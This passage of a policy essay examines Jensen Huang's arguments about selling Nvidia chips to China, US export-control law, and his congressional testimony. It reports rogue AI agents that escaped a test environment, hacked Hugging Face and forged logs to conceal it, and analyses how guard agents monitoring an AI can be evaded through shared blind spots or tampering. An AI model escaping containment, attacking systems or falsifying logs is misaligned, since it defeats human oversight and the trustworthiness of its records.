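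Such distrust is a good reason not to rely on China's promises, but talks can be useful without trust. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials believe safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, quoted by ThePrint, expected limited results but thought a channel for sharing observations would be an important start.

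### What the two governments could check

Huang wanted an agreement on what people must not do with AI. For cyber attacks, such an agreement would be unusually hard to check.

The governments would first have to define the forbidden act. Both spy on foreign computers and neither is likely to stop, so a ban on all hacking would fail at once. A ban on using AI to disable power grids or hospitals is easier to imagine. But an intruder who breaks into a power company to steal documents uses much the same methods as one preparing to cut the power, and the victim may not be able to tell the two apart until it is too late.

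The victim would also have to discover the attack, establish that an AI model had carried it out, and trace it to a government. Investigators often have to keep part of the evidence secret, because publishing it would reveal how they gathered it. An accused government could deny everything and ask for proof.

Inspecting data centres would be more direct. Inspectors would need to know where the large clusters of chips are and see trustworthy records of what has run on them. Each government would fear that the other's inspectors would steal its models. Even full access might not be enough, because a thousand copies of a Mythos-class model can do serious damage. A government could hide the few chips needed to run them more easily than it could hide a large training run.

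Promises about published models are much easier to check. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with GLM-5.3. If both countries agreed to test their models for cyber skills before release, each could repeat the other's tests afterwards and see whether the results matched. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected would be a step towards this. Such checks would not cover a model that an army or intelligence service kept to itself.

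Proposals for the new channel would mostly leave out the kind of deliberate attack Patel was asking about. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments. It would cover shared dangers, such as malfunctions, stolen models and misuse by criminals, and leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, also argue for a narrow scope and regular meetings, because earlier U.S.-China dialogues lasted when they had these features and both sides benefited. This is sensible advice for keeping the talks going.

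A narrow channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. CISS has published a warning that a government could misread a cyber incident caused by AI as deliberate escalation. The Jerusalem Post gives an example of how that might happen. In July nearly 700 rogue AI agents built on OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face and forged logs to hide what they had done. (An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by itself.) If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an American attack, and a call from Washington might have helped.

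### Thousands of agents guarding one

Huang's other remedy was defensive AI. He was "delighted" that models had become good at finding bugs, which he said AI is supposed to do. He told Patel about start-ups working towards a future where thousands of AI agents surround each powerful one and keep it safe. He said it would be "kind of insane" to have an agent running with nobody watching it.

More guards help if they make different mistakes. Suppose each guard misses one harmful action in ten. If their errors are independent, three guards will all miss the same action one time in a thousand. But guards built on the same model tend to miss the same things. If 5% of harmful actions look innocent to all of them, a thousand guards will still miss that 5%, and a clever attacker will look for exactly those actions. The number of guards matters less than how different they are and whether the agent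 they watch can tamper with what they see. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were trying to tamper in this way when they forged the logs.

Even excellent guards would protect only against agents whose owners want them to behave. A government using a Mythos-class model to break into American banks will not surround it with agents that stop it. The guards Huang described could help with accidents and runaway agents, but Patel was asking about deliberate use.

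Huang's argument about AI guards answers Patel better if the guards work for the victim. Defenders can run their own agents to watch networks and look for flaws before attackers find them, and America has far more chips for this than China does. But each chip sold to China narrows that lead a little, so this defence of Huang's position also gives Patel an argument against selling. Finding and fixing flaws is also held back by a shortage of people, since volunteers were already patching open-source software far more slowly than AI reported problems in it.

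Huang said that all this defensive work needs open models, many of which come from China. He had a point, because a security researcher anywhere can study an open-weight model and build tools on it without asking permission, whereas Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview for Project Glasswing. But attackers can do the same with an open-weight model, and they can also strip out its safeguards. Open models also undermine Huang's first remedy, an agreement between Washington and Beijing, because it doesn't bind a criminal who has already downloaded the model.

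Patel hadn't proposed any restriction on open models, and Americans can download Chinese ones whether or not Nvidia sells chips to China. At most, Huang could argue that Chinese labs with fewer chips would have less to give away. That is probably true, but he would be conceding that chips affect what those labs can build.

### What Huang admitted

Huang made three remarks that critics could fairly call admissions. In each, he conceded something Patel needed for his argument, though less than he seems to when the remark is quoted alone.

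The first came when Patel described a scenario in which Chinese companies used Nvidia hardware to build the next Mythos before anyone else and found the flaws in American software. "It's not good," Huang said, and added, "So let's not let it happen." He did not accept that selling chips would make this more likely, and he did not explain at that point how to prevent it.

The second was "There's no guarantee either way," his reply when Patel asked how building on American technology would stop Chinese developers from launching attacks. Huang was conceding that the tech stack offers no sure protection, but also pointing out that refusing to sell offers none either. This is true, but Patel had not asked for a guarantee. A policy can be worth having because it delays an attack or makes it smaller, and Huang's reply does not address that possibility.

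The third was the most damaging, because he attached no reservation to it: "And of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"

In these three remarks, Huang conceded most of Patel's case. He agreed that a Chinese lead in such models would be bad, that American technology would not reliably prevent attacks, and that sales would give China more computing power. Patel only needed to add that the extra computing power would bring the bad outcome sooner or make it worse. Huang's only real defence against this was his claim that China already had all the computing power it needed. If that claim is wrong, or is true for training one model but not for running many copies of it, he had no other reason to deny that the sales have a downside.

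Huang also readily agreed that the United States should have the advantage, saying, "We should always be first and we should always have more." He said American labs should hear about Nvidia's best chips first and have the first chance to buy them, and that nobody was proposing to "ship everything to China at all times." He granted that America would be further ahead if the rest of the world had no computing power, but said this would never happen.

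These statements make his position more moderate than the angriest exchanges suggest. They are also hard to reconcile with his claim that more chips would make no difference to China. If it matters that America has the most chips and gets them first, then the size of its lead matters, and sales to China shrink that lead. And if some chips should stay in America, there must be a reason, but Huang never gave one, and Patel never asked which chips he would refuse to sell, or why.

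### A different cost

Near the end of the argument, Patel tried once more, asking Huang to set aside the benefits of chip sales for a moment. He said that with more computing power, China might have built a Mythos-class model earlier and deployed it widely, which would have been very bad. He asked whether Huang acknowledged this as a potential downside.

Huang said, "I'll also tell you the potential cost," and repeated his warning about what would follow if Nvidia gave up the Chinese market.

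Huang named the lost market as the cost, but that is a cost of refusing to sell, and Patel had asked about a cost of selling. The two are easy to confuse because selling is worth doing when its benefit is greater than its cost, and refusing to sell means losing that benefit. Huang was therefore describing the benefit again, which Patel had asked him to leave aside, and he never put a value on the cost of selling.

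The word "also" leaves a little room for doubt, because Huang may have meant that the downside Patel described was real but that there was another to weigh against it. If so, he could have said yes and argued that the one he raised was larger. This would have conceded very little, since he had already agreed that a Chinese lead would be bad and that sales would add computing power.

Patel was also slow to concede points. When Huang asked him to acknowledge that any extra sale is good for the American technology industry, he began "I actually don't…" and returned to cyber attacks. But he later acknowledged more of Huang's side than Huang did of his, describing the dispute as a potential benefit weighed against a potential cost.

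In *Jensen's Puzzling Logic* (2026), the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz wrote that Huang "evaded time and again" when asked about this threat and refused even to entertain the possibility that chip sales could strengthen China's cyber warfare. The charge of evasion is fair for the question about cost, but Huang did entertain the possibility, although he only said "So what?" in response, so Kantrowitz goes too far in saying he refused to.

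Kantrowitz offered a sympathetic explanation, that Huang has to satisfy the American government, China's leaders, his employees, the public and his shareholders at once. A frank answer about Chinese cyber attacks might have offended Beijing or given Washington a reason to tighten the rules. Kantrowitz thought these pressures may have kept Huang from making his best case, that exporting Nvidia's technology makes it more likely that AI models will carry American values. He believed Huang had hinted at this argument when he talked about models spreading on the American tech stack.

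That would not have been a strong case. A chip does the same arithmetic whatever the model has learned. A model's values come from its training data and the choices of the lab that builds it. DeepSeek started out on Nvidia chips and remained subject to Chinese law. Huang would have done better to admit the downside and argue that it was small.

Patel's way of asking gave Huang room to avoid this. Patel made several separate claims before his final question, about what computing power does, what models can do, and why America got there first, so Huang could respond to whichever part he liked. One listener suggested in the comments on the interview that Patel should have asked narrower questions one at a time. The first would ask whether Huang thought that selling chips would not speed up Chinese AI at all, because Chinese factories would make up the whole difference. The second would ask whether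 he thought that foreign models would pose no serious cyber threat to America in the next few years. The listener expected the first question to force a concession, but admitted that this is hard to do in the middle of an argument.

Patel had tried something close to the first question, asking why Huang thought Huawei would exactly replace any computing power that Nvidia didn't ship. "It's completely…" Huang began, then broke off and said that China's chip industry was gigantic. Patel moved on to comparing the specifications of the two companies' chips without asking him to finish his answer.

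## What the law asks of a chip seller, and what Huang has said since

Patel and Huang argued about what the United States should allow, and said little about what the law already required of Nvidia. A chip seller can have three kinds of duty. The first is a legal duty to obey the export rules. The second is a duty of care, which means taking reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, even where no rule requires them. The third is a duty of candour, which means telling the government truthfully what its products can do and who is getting them, even when not asked directly. These duties overlap, since a company that lies in a licence application also breaks the law, but a seller can obey every rule and still neglect care and candour.

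### Which chips need a licence

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its *Steps for Using the EAR* explains how exporters can work out their obligations, which depend mainly on how the control list classifies the product, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. A product whose classification doesn't require a licence may still need one because of the buyer or the use.

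For AI chips, the classification depends mainly on a score called total processing performance. This is the chip's speed in trillions of calculations a second, multiplied by the bits in each number. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, so the score stays about the same whichever format the maker advertises. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for China, and some lower-scoring chips do too. The H200 performs about 1,980 trillion calculations a second at 8 bits, so it scores about 15,800.

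Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse such a licence. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and read memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is below both limits. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, exceeds both, scoring at least 54,000 and reading memory at 8,000 gigabytes a second. Huawei's 910C, China's main chip at the time, would score about 12,500 and reads memory at 3,200 gigabytes a second, so BIS can approve chips considerably better than it.

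President Trump had announced in December 2025 that he would allow these sales in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra. When BIS announced the rule, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang made a similar argument to Patel three months later.

An applicant must certify that the exports will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. Its total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm the chips perform as the application describes.

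These conditions partly answer Mowshowitz's objection that every chip sold to China is one that another customer doesn't get. But they protect only customers in the United States, so a European company might still wait longer. The cap also means that Nvidia could export the three million H200s that the Council on Foreign Relations considered only if it had shipped six million to American users.

BIS wanted the conditions to ensure that the destination country's computing capabilities do not exceed America's. This relative test is closer to Huang's view, that America should always have more computing power, than to Patel's worry about what a Chinese lab could do with each extra chip.

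Oddly, the rule also depends on where a Chinese company wants to use the chips. BIS reviews applications for H200s case by case if the data centre is in China, but still presumes that it will refuse if the data centre is in Malaysia. The company may be able to rent chips in Malaysia from somebody else. At the Senate hearing in December, Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, complained of reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

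### What counts as knowledge

Some export rules apply only if the seller knows about a forbidden use or user. The regulations define knowledge broadly, so a seller can't escape these rules simply by saying that nobody told it. BIS's definition includes "awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials may infer this awareness if the seller consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning more. According to NYU's compliance and enforcement blog, the export rules have used this standard since 1996 to address wilful blindness. American law on foreign bribery has used the same test since 1988 against companies that pay bribes through agents and avoid asking what the agents do with the money.

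The regulations don't give a percentage for a "high probability". Suppose a seller hears that a customer shares an address with an army research institute. The seller can't be sure the army is the real buyer, but if it ships the chips without asking, investigators could later treat the decision not to ask as evidence of knowledge.

On 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) applied this standard to AI in a policy statement. It had determined that access to advanced chips for training AI models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The statement describes three activities that may need a licence:

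- exporting chips to a company, such as a cloud provider, that the exporter knows will use them to train models for a party with its headquarters in one of those countries;
- transferring chips that are already abroad to a new user or a new use, knowing that they will serve the same purpose;
- providing support or services as an American person or company, knowing that the work may assist such training.

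In each case the seller must also know that the model will serve a military-intelligence or weapons purpose. It isn't enough that a Chinese company will train it.

The statement is guidance and doesn't change the regulations, but it can change what a company is treated as knowing. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* argues that guidance of this kind gives exporters knowledge that can trigger a licence requirement. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* makes the more cautious prediction that the statement will let BIS attribute knowledge to a cloud provider "in some cases".

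The cautious reading seems better. A general warning that Chinese AI might help the Chinese army gives a seller little information about a particular customer. If BIS treated every Chinese lab as a probable arm of military intelligence, its later decision to review H200 sales case by case would make little sense. The warning matters more when a seller also has specific reasons for suspicion, because the seller can no longer claim it didn't see why those reasons mattered.

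A company that knowingly breaks these rules can face civil or criminal penalties, including fines, imprisonment and the loss of its export privileges, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Even if a foreign company has broken no rule, BIS can put it on the Entity List (a register of parties that need a licence to receive American goods) for training a model that could support such uses.

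### Checking the customer

BIS publishes a list of red flags that should make an exporter ask questions. One of the oldest is a customer who is reluctant to explain what a product is for. An exporter that sees a red flag has to resolve it before shipping. Without a red flag, under BIS's guidance, exporters generally have no duty to verify what the customer tells them.

In May 2025, BIS added advice for AI chips, recommending extra review of data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, according to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence* explains that BIS singled out these sites because they could hold enough chips to train models for countries of concern.

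That threshold may be too high. DePue estimates that the main training runs for several recent Chinese models each used at most about 3,000 Blackwell chips. If each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment draws 2 kilowatts, 3,000 chips would need only 6 megawatts. A site large enough to train one of these models could therefore avoid the extra review, although an exporter would still have to act on any other red flag.

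The January 2026 rule requires more than the general guidance does. The application must describe how the buyer will screen its own customers and secure the building. If the buyer rents out computing power, the buyer must limit who can use it for training or inference. The applicant must also list the remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, including users elsewhere whose ultimate parent company is in one of them. This gives the seller some of what it needs to know about who will use the chips, but the seller still depends on the buyer to name its customers honestly and keep screening new ones after the chips have arrived.

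### A licensed sale that leads to a Mythos-class model

Suppose Nvidia applies to sell H200s to a cloud company in China. This is realistic because the US government had approved licences for selected Chinese customers by May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*, though Nvidia had stopped these shipments by November. The cloud company names its customers, describes its screening and promises to keep forbidden parties out. BIS approves the licence and Nvidia ships the chips. A year later, a private AI lab rents them and trains a model that finds and exploits zero-days as well as Mythos Preview did.

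Before the sale, Nvidia had to make truthful certifications and resolve any red flags. It could not ship if it knew that an army intelligence unit was behind the order. If Nvidia met these requirements, the sale would remain legal even though the lab later used the chips to train the kind of model Patel feared.

Nvidia might not have been able to spot the risk from the lab's plans either. Cyber skill can come with general improvements in programming, as it did for Mythos Preview, so a Chinese lab could honestly describe its project as a coding assistant and end up with a model that can attack a power company.

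It would not matter much if Nvidia had expected this. Since Zhipu released GLM-5.3, a seller has had good reason to think that a leading Chinese lab may build a model with strong hacking skills. But the May 2025 guidance applies when a seller has knowledge of a use for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, and skill at hacking is neither. In export law, weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. When BIS issued the guidance, a military-intelligence user meant an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces. China's civilian spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, is separate from the armed forces, although other rules on military users may cover it.

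Nvidia could not have gone ahead if the cloud company had told it that an army intelligence unit would rent the chips. It also could not have gone ahead if the company had refused to name its largest customer and Nvidia had decided not to press the point, because BIS forbids exporters to "self-blind".

If the lab gives the finished model to army intelligence after the sale, the legality of the sale still depends on what Nvidia knew at the time. But once Nvidia learns of the arrangement, it can't keep sending chips or providing engineering support for the lab's next model without a licence. The cloud company would also need permission before knowingly providing the chips for such work. BIS could put the lab on the Entity List, though the lab would keep the model it had already trained.

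The May guidance is about training, but Patel was at least as worried about inference. The underlying rule is wider, since an exporter that knows its chips are going to a military-intelligence unit needs a licence whether the unit will train a model or run one. The law is weaker against a lab that publishes its model, as Zhipu did, because the original buyer's promises don't bind the people who download it.

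The law controls who gets the chips and, in a few cases, what they can be used for. It does not make a model's ability to break into computers a reason to refuse a sale. A duty of care would begin roughly where the law stops. If Nvidia's engineers learned that a customer was building a model with dangerous cyber capabilities, the company could decline to sell that customer more chips even though the rules allowed it. Under a duty of candour, Nvidia would also tell BIS what they had learned.

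### The bills before Congress

Congress was considering two bipartisan bills when Huang testified in December, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Chip Security Act, as introduced, would require advanced chips to have a way to confirm their location. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block chip sales to adversaries, much as it can with arms sales.

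The first bill would help catch smugglers, but in the licensed sale described above, every chip is where it is supposed to be. The second would let Congress stop such a sale in advance. Members would still have to predict what the buyer's customers might build, and they would know less about those customers than the seller does.

Scott wanted to add Republican senators' export legislation to the annual defence bill. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of successfully lobbying against similar provisions the year before (Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking*). On 4 December, the chairmen of the two House committees investigating Nvidia also called on Congress to pass export legislation before the end of the year.

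### "Don't ship the product"

Huang returned to the subject of responsibility in September 2026, in an interview with the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein about the rogue OpenAI agents that had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. "If your product is not ready to ship, don't ship the product," Huang said (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). He added that if labs truly had no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

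Klein mentioned a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI labs warned that competition made it hard for a company to slow down alone. Huang disagreed, saying nobody was forcing the labs to release untested products. He pointed out that companies can face civil and possibly criminal liability for unsafe ones. He supported the letter's call for outside safety auditors. He said Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most labs put 80% into making their models more capable.

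Here Huang accepted that there is a duty of care but assigned it to the companies that make models. A good argument for this is that a lab can test its model, train it to refuse harmful requests and decide whether to release it, while a chip designer can do none of these things. In most industries, the maker of a finished product also knows more about its dangers than the supplier of a component.

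But the argument is much weaker for the case Patel described. American courts can punish an American lab for a careless release, but they have little power over a lab in China and none over a government that wants the model to attack. Huang was talking to Klein about products that get out of their makers' control, while Patel's hackers would be doing what their owners wanted.

A supplier also chooses whom to supply. A chemical company doesn't have to inspect every use of its fertiliser, but most people would blame it for selling a truckload to a customer who seemed likely to make a bomb. Huang's standard for labs doesn't cover what Nvidia should do when it suspects that a model maker will act irresponsibly. He predicted that the computing power labs use for evaluation could grow tenfold. If so, stricter duties for model makers would bring Nvidia more business.

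In July, the White House's top science official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building its Kimi model by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. He said Moonshot had copied Anthropic's technology this way and had probably used Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). The accusation should make a seller ask Moonshot more questions, but it is not by itself evidence of a military-intelligence use. It therefore would not give Nvidia the kind of knowledge that the May 2025 guidance is about.

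### Under oath in the House

On 1 December, two House committees questioned Huang behind closed doors. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he repeatedly said he was unfamiliar with the military or national security uses of Nvidia's technology and would defer to the US government on them. He also said he did not know that the Chinese military used Nvidia chips.

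This summary comes from the committee's Republican majority, under the heading "Not Qualified to Make National Security Judgements for USA", so its choice of material is not neutral. The committees released the full transcript three days later. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) highlights excerpts that the committee thought showed "willful blindness". One caption describes Huang as willing to sell chips to a company involved in genocide if the sale was legal, and another describes him as accepting the need for strong licensing rules and action against smuggling.

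If the committee has represented him fairly, Huang's answers imply that Nvidia's only responsibility is to obey the law. On this view, the government decides which uses are dangerous, and Nvidia sells whatever the government allows. That is a respectable position for a company, because elected governments answer to the public for security policy, and few people would want a chip company to run its own foreign policy.

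But deferring to the government works only if the government has the facts, and the rules require the seller to provide many of them. BIS asks the applicant who the users are, how the buyer will screen them and what the chips can do. If BIS relies on Nvidia to describe its customers, and Nvidia relies on the government to recognise which of them are dangerous, each may assume the other has done the checking. A duty of candour would matter most then. Huang could leave the decision to the government and still find out how the Chinese military used his chips, so that he could tell the officials responsible for deciding.

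The government may have kept information from Nvidia as well. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, asked why the administration had not told Nvidia about its security concerns, vetted H200 licence applications carefully or adopted new rules against smuggling.

Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times in nearly twelve hours of testimony, according to *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times when questioned* (Ruwitch, 2026). According to the committee, the things he could not recall or did not know included what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had bought billions of dollars' worth of its chips. A witness who can't remember is right to say so, and a chief executive doesn't know every customer. Huang told the committees that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general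 counsel, was responsible for customer checks and export compliance.

### What Nvidia knew about Megaspeed

American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of this and was still looking into it. The Justice Department was investigating too, though one of its officials told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (*Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

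Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. A spokesperson called the decision voluntary, because Megaspeed was not on the Entity List and BIS had not sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter about it. Such a letter is a formal notice that a company needs a licence to ship to a particular customer. The decision counts in Nvidia's favour, because the company refused business before the government made it do so. But Commerce Department investigators had asked for Nvidia's Megaspeed sales records a month earlier, as Gioino pointed out, so Nvidia had some warning.

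The missing letter does not settle whether Nvidia met its legal duty, because a seller can have knowledge without one. Huang's account to senators suggests that Nvidia might have had it. He said Nvidia had inspected shipments at Megaspeed, where chips often sat in boxes for weeks or months before being installed, and at some point got the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes." Teter then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Two days before Huang gave senators this account, he could not recall or did not know why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, by the House committee's account.

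A customer who blocks an inspection raises an obvious red flag. If Nvidia stopped shipping as soon as Megaspeed became evasive, its checks worked, though rather late. If it kept shipping for months afterward, it would be much harder for Nvidia to deny that it had avoided learning the truth.

Megaspeed's ownership also matters because a buyer outside China may need a licence if its parent company is Chinese. Senator Ruben Gallego told Huang that a holding company belonging to a Megaspeed executive had owned the firm. Huang replied that he had never heard of the holding company and remembered Megaspeed as a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner, according to the transcript by Decoding Fox News. He also told senators that Nvidia had learned of some of Megaspeed's affiliates only from recent news reports. A supplier checking such a large customer would normally want to know who owned it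 and which companies it controlled.

### "They're not my customers"

Nvidia had declined an earlier invitation from the Senate Banking Committee. In a letter of 6 June, Nvidia (2026) told Warren that its representative could not attend a hearing on AI five days later. Companies often decline invitations, and the hearing's title was about innovation, affordability and American dominance rather than smuggling. Still, attending would have given Nvidia a chance to answer questions about China in public less than two months after the interview with Patel.

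When Huang did appear, on 3 December, he told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He said Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, whose machines go to data centres and cloud companies, and that the smuggling happens later in that chain. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) lists this admission first.

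The admission also weakens Huang's argument to Patel in April, which treated the export controls as keeping American chips out of Chinese hands and so pushing developers towards Huawei. If smugglers were supplying Nvidia chips all along, the controls blocked fewer chips than that argument assumed. DePue's finding of Blackwell traces in recent Chinese models also suggests this, although the labs could have rented those chips abroad.

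Huang said Nvidia had complied with the export rules. In his opening statement, he said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or would do so. CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) summarized this as a denial that the company had knowingly sold to such customers. Huang's wording is narrower than the legal test. A company that honestly doesn't believe a customer is diverting chips can still legally count as knowing it, if the company saw a high probability of diversion or avoided finding out. Huang's general claim of compliance covers those cases too, but he gave senators less detail to support it.

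Huang did tell Scott that full compliance with the law was not enough, and that Nvidia also needed to work with the government to protect the whole supply chain. He said the company had created new oversight positions and built a system called Fleet Intelligence, which helps confirm the identity and location of chips Nvidia has sold. He added that some customers and countries might not accept it.

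A duty of care would require measures like these, and Nvidia deserves some credit for them. But they deal with smuggling. Fleet Intelligence could show that a chip has moved from Singapore to Shanghai, but not what its owner is doing with it. It would not have flagged the licensed sale to a Chinese cloud company.

Senator Andy Kim asked how Nvidia oversees companies that rent computing power to others, including customers who might have links to China's military. Huang called it "precisely one of the challenges, because obviously they're not my customers". The difficulty is real, because a chip designer has no contract with someone who rents time on another company's server. But Nvidia has some influence over the company that rents out the server, because it can refuse to sell that company more chips. The January rule uses this influence by making a Chinese buyer's screening part of the licence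 application.

Huang's position on sales to China had changed little since April. He told Senator Katie Britt that American companies should be able to compete abroad with older generations of their technology if the government permitted it. Britt called this "totally unacceptable". Huang's answer was the more moderate version of what he had told Patel, and he again left the decision about security to the government.

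Reports of the hearing concentrate on smuggling, Megaspeed and Huang's relations with the White House. Like Kim's question, an exchange with Senator Jim Banks came close to Patel's scenario. In a clip posted by Rupar (2026), Banks read a headline from that morning about Nvidia chips helping to train the AI of a Chinese satellite, which Iran then used to attack American troops. When Banks asked Huang how that made him feel, Huang said, "Terrible, sir."

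The headline described nearly the same sequence as Patel's argument, from American chips to a Chinese AI system to an attack on Americans. It involved a satellite and soldiers, while Patel had talked about software and companies, so Huang did not have to say anything under oath about a Mythos-class model. But Banks was asking about a reported attack, not a possible one. When he asked how such a thing could happen, Huang said, "I don't know," and did not reply that China already had enough chips or that the sale had helped the American tech stack.

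## The War on the Rocks analysis: what a chip seller owes the public

At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Banks asked how Nvidia chips could have contributed to an attack on American troops, and Huang said he didn't know. Six months earlier, in his essay of 29 May, Barry had argued that people who build strategically important technology should tell the government, publicly and on the record, what it could do in an adversary's hands. His argument is about candour, so someone could agree with Huang about selling chips to China and still think he should have answered Patel differently.

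### The transmission function

Barry is co-founder and managing partner of Blackbird, a venture firm that invests in defence technology and in products with both civilian and military uses. He used to fly for the US Army's 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment, and he is president of the Special Operations Association of America. His essay proposes, roughly, closer ties between the Pentagon and technology companies, and his firm could profit from them. But most of the essay rests on history and on the interview, and readers can check both.

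Barry starts from the claim that a government knows less about a powerful technology than the companies that make it, so if executives keep quiet, officials end up regulating something they don't understand. He calls the passing of this knowledge from industry to government the "transmission function". He thinks every effective American system of export controls in the past half-century relied on it, although no law required it. In his view, Anthropic and OpenAI still perform it in different ways, but Huang declined to when Patel questioned him. Barry therefore wants a Pentagon task force in which executives would have to commit themselves publicly.

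He thought this was urgent because Anthropic expected other leading labs to match Mythos Preview within six to eighteen months. Within about five months, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came close to it at writing exploits.

Barry concedes to Huang that America would lose influence over technical standards as well as revenue by giving up the chip market, and that controls could make Chinese models running on Huawei chips the default in poorer countries. He also takes seriously a warning from Peter Wennink, former head of the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the patterns on advanced chips. Wennink predicted that China would build such machines itself if it could not buy them. Barry replies that today's controls are one decision in a long series. He argues that a technological lead gains time, and that officials need the industry's knowledge to decide how to use it.

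His two favourable examples fit his definition poorly. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, but refused to let the military use its Claude models without restriction for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously kept for foreign adversaries such as Huawei. Anthropic sued, and a judge blocked the designation in late March. Within hours of the designation, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted "any lawful purpose" as the starting point, which Anthropic had refused to do, and negotiated limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It had to revise the deal within days after protests from its staff and others.

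Both disputes were about what the American government may do with a model, and officials learned little from them about what an adversary could do with one. Much better examples of candour in Barry's sense are Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and its decision to give up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

The comparison with Huang also leaves out a difference in incentives. When a model maker warns that its model is dangerous, it also advertises how capable the model is. Barry partly concedes this when he allows that Anthropic may have judged correctly what its refusals were worth to its brand. Huang would get no such benefit, because a warning about the harm Nvidia's chips could do in China would give officials a reason to stop him selling there. If disclosure is voluntary, the companies with the most sales to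 lose will therefore disclose the least. That is an argument for Barry's task force, though it makes Huang's reticence look less like a personal failing.

### What Bucy's task force recommended

Barry's model for candour is J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments. In the mid-1970s Bucy chaired a task force on exports for the Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts advising the Pentagon. Barry calls him the company's president at the time, but he appears in the task force's membership list as executive vice president. The other members included executives from General Electric and McDonnell Douglas and officials from the CIA, the Commerce Department and the White House. Gordon Moore of Intel sat on the panel that studied semiconductors.

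The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) presented the task force's findings on four industries: airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices, which include computer chips. All four panels concluded that the government should above all protect design and manufacturing knowledge. A country that learns to make a product keeps that knowledge permanently and builds on it.

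The task force ranked 17 ways technology passes between countries. It put building a complete factory for the buyer at the top, and selling products without operating or maintenance data near the bottom, in a group it wanted to free from controls. It thought engineers who took a product apart rarely learned how to manufacture it by current methods. It wanted strict control of know-how and of "keystone" equipment, the one special machine that completes an otherwise general-purpose production line.

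So Bucy's group asked the government to control fewer exports, but to control some more tightly. It recommended dropping controls on products with no direct military significance and suggested a goal of answering 90% of licence requests within ten days. Exporters such as Texas Instruments stood to gain from both changes. Barry describes candour as a duty even when it is commercially inconvenient, but Bucy's advice was fairly convenient for his industry.

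Barry also credits the task force with making industry state which technologies gave an adversary which capabilities, but the published report does less. The Pentagon had asked for a list of every technology that needed protection, and Bucy wrote in his covering memorandum that the task force had not attempted one. The four panels gave more detail in separate reports, while the main report left the Defense Department to identify the critical technologies later, with help from advisory committees.

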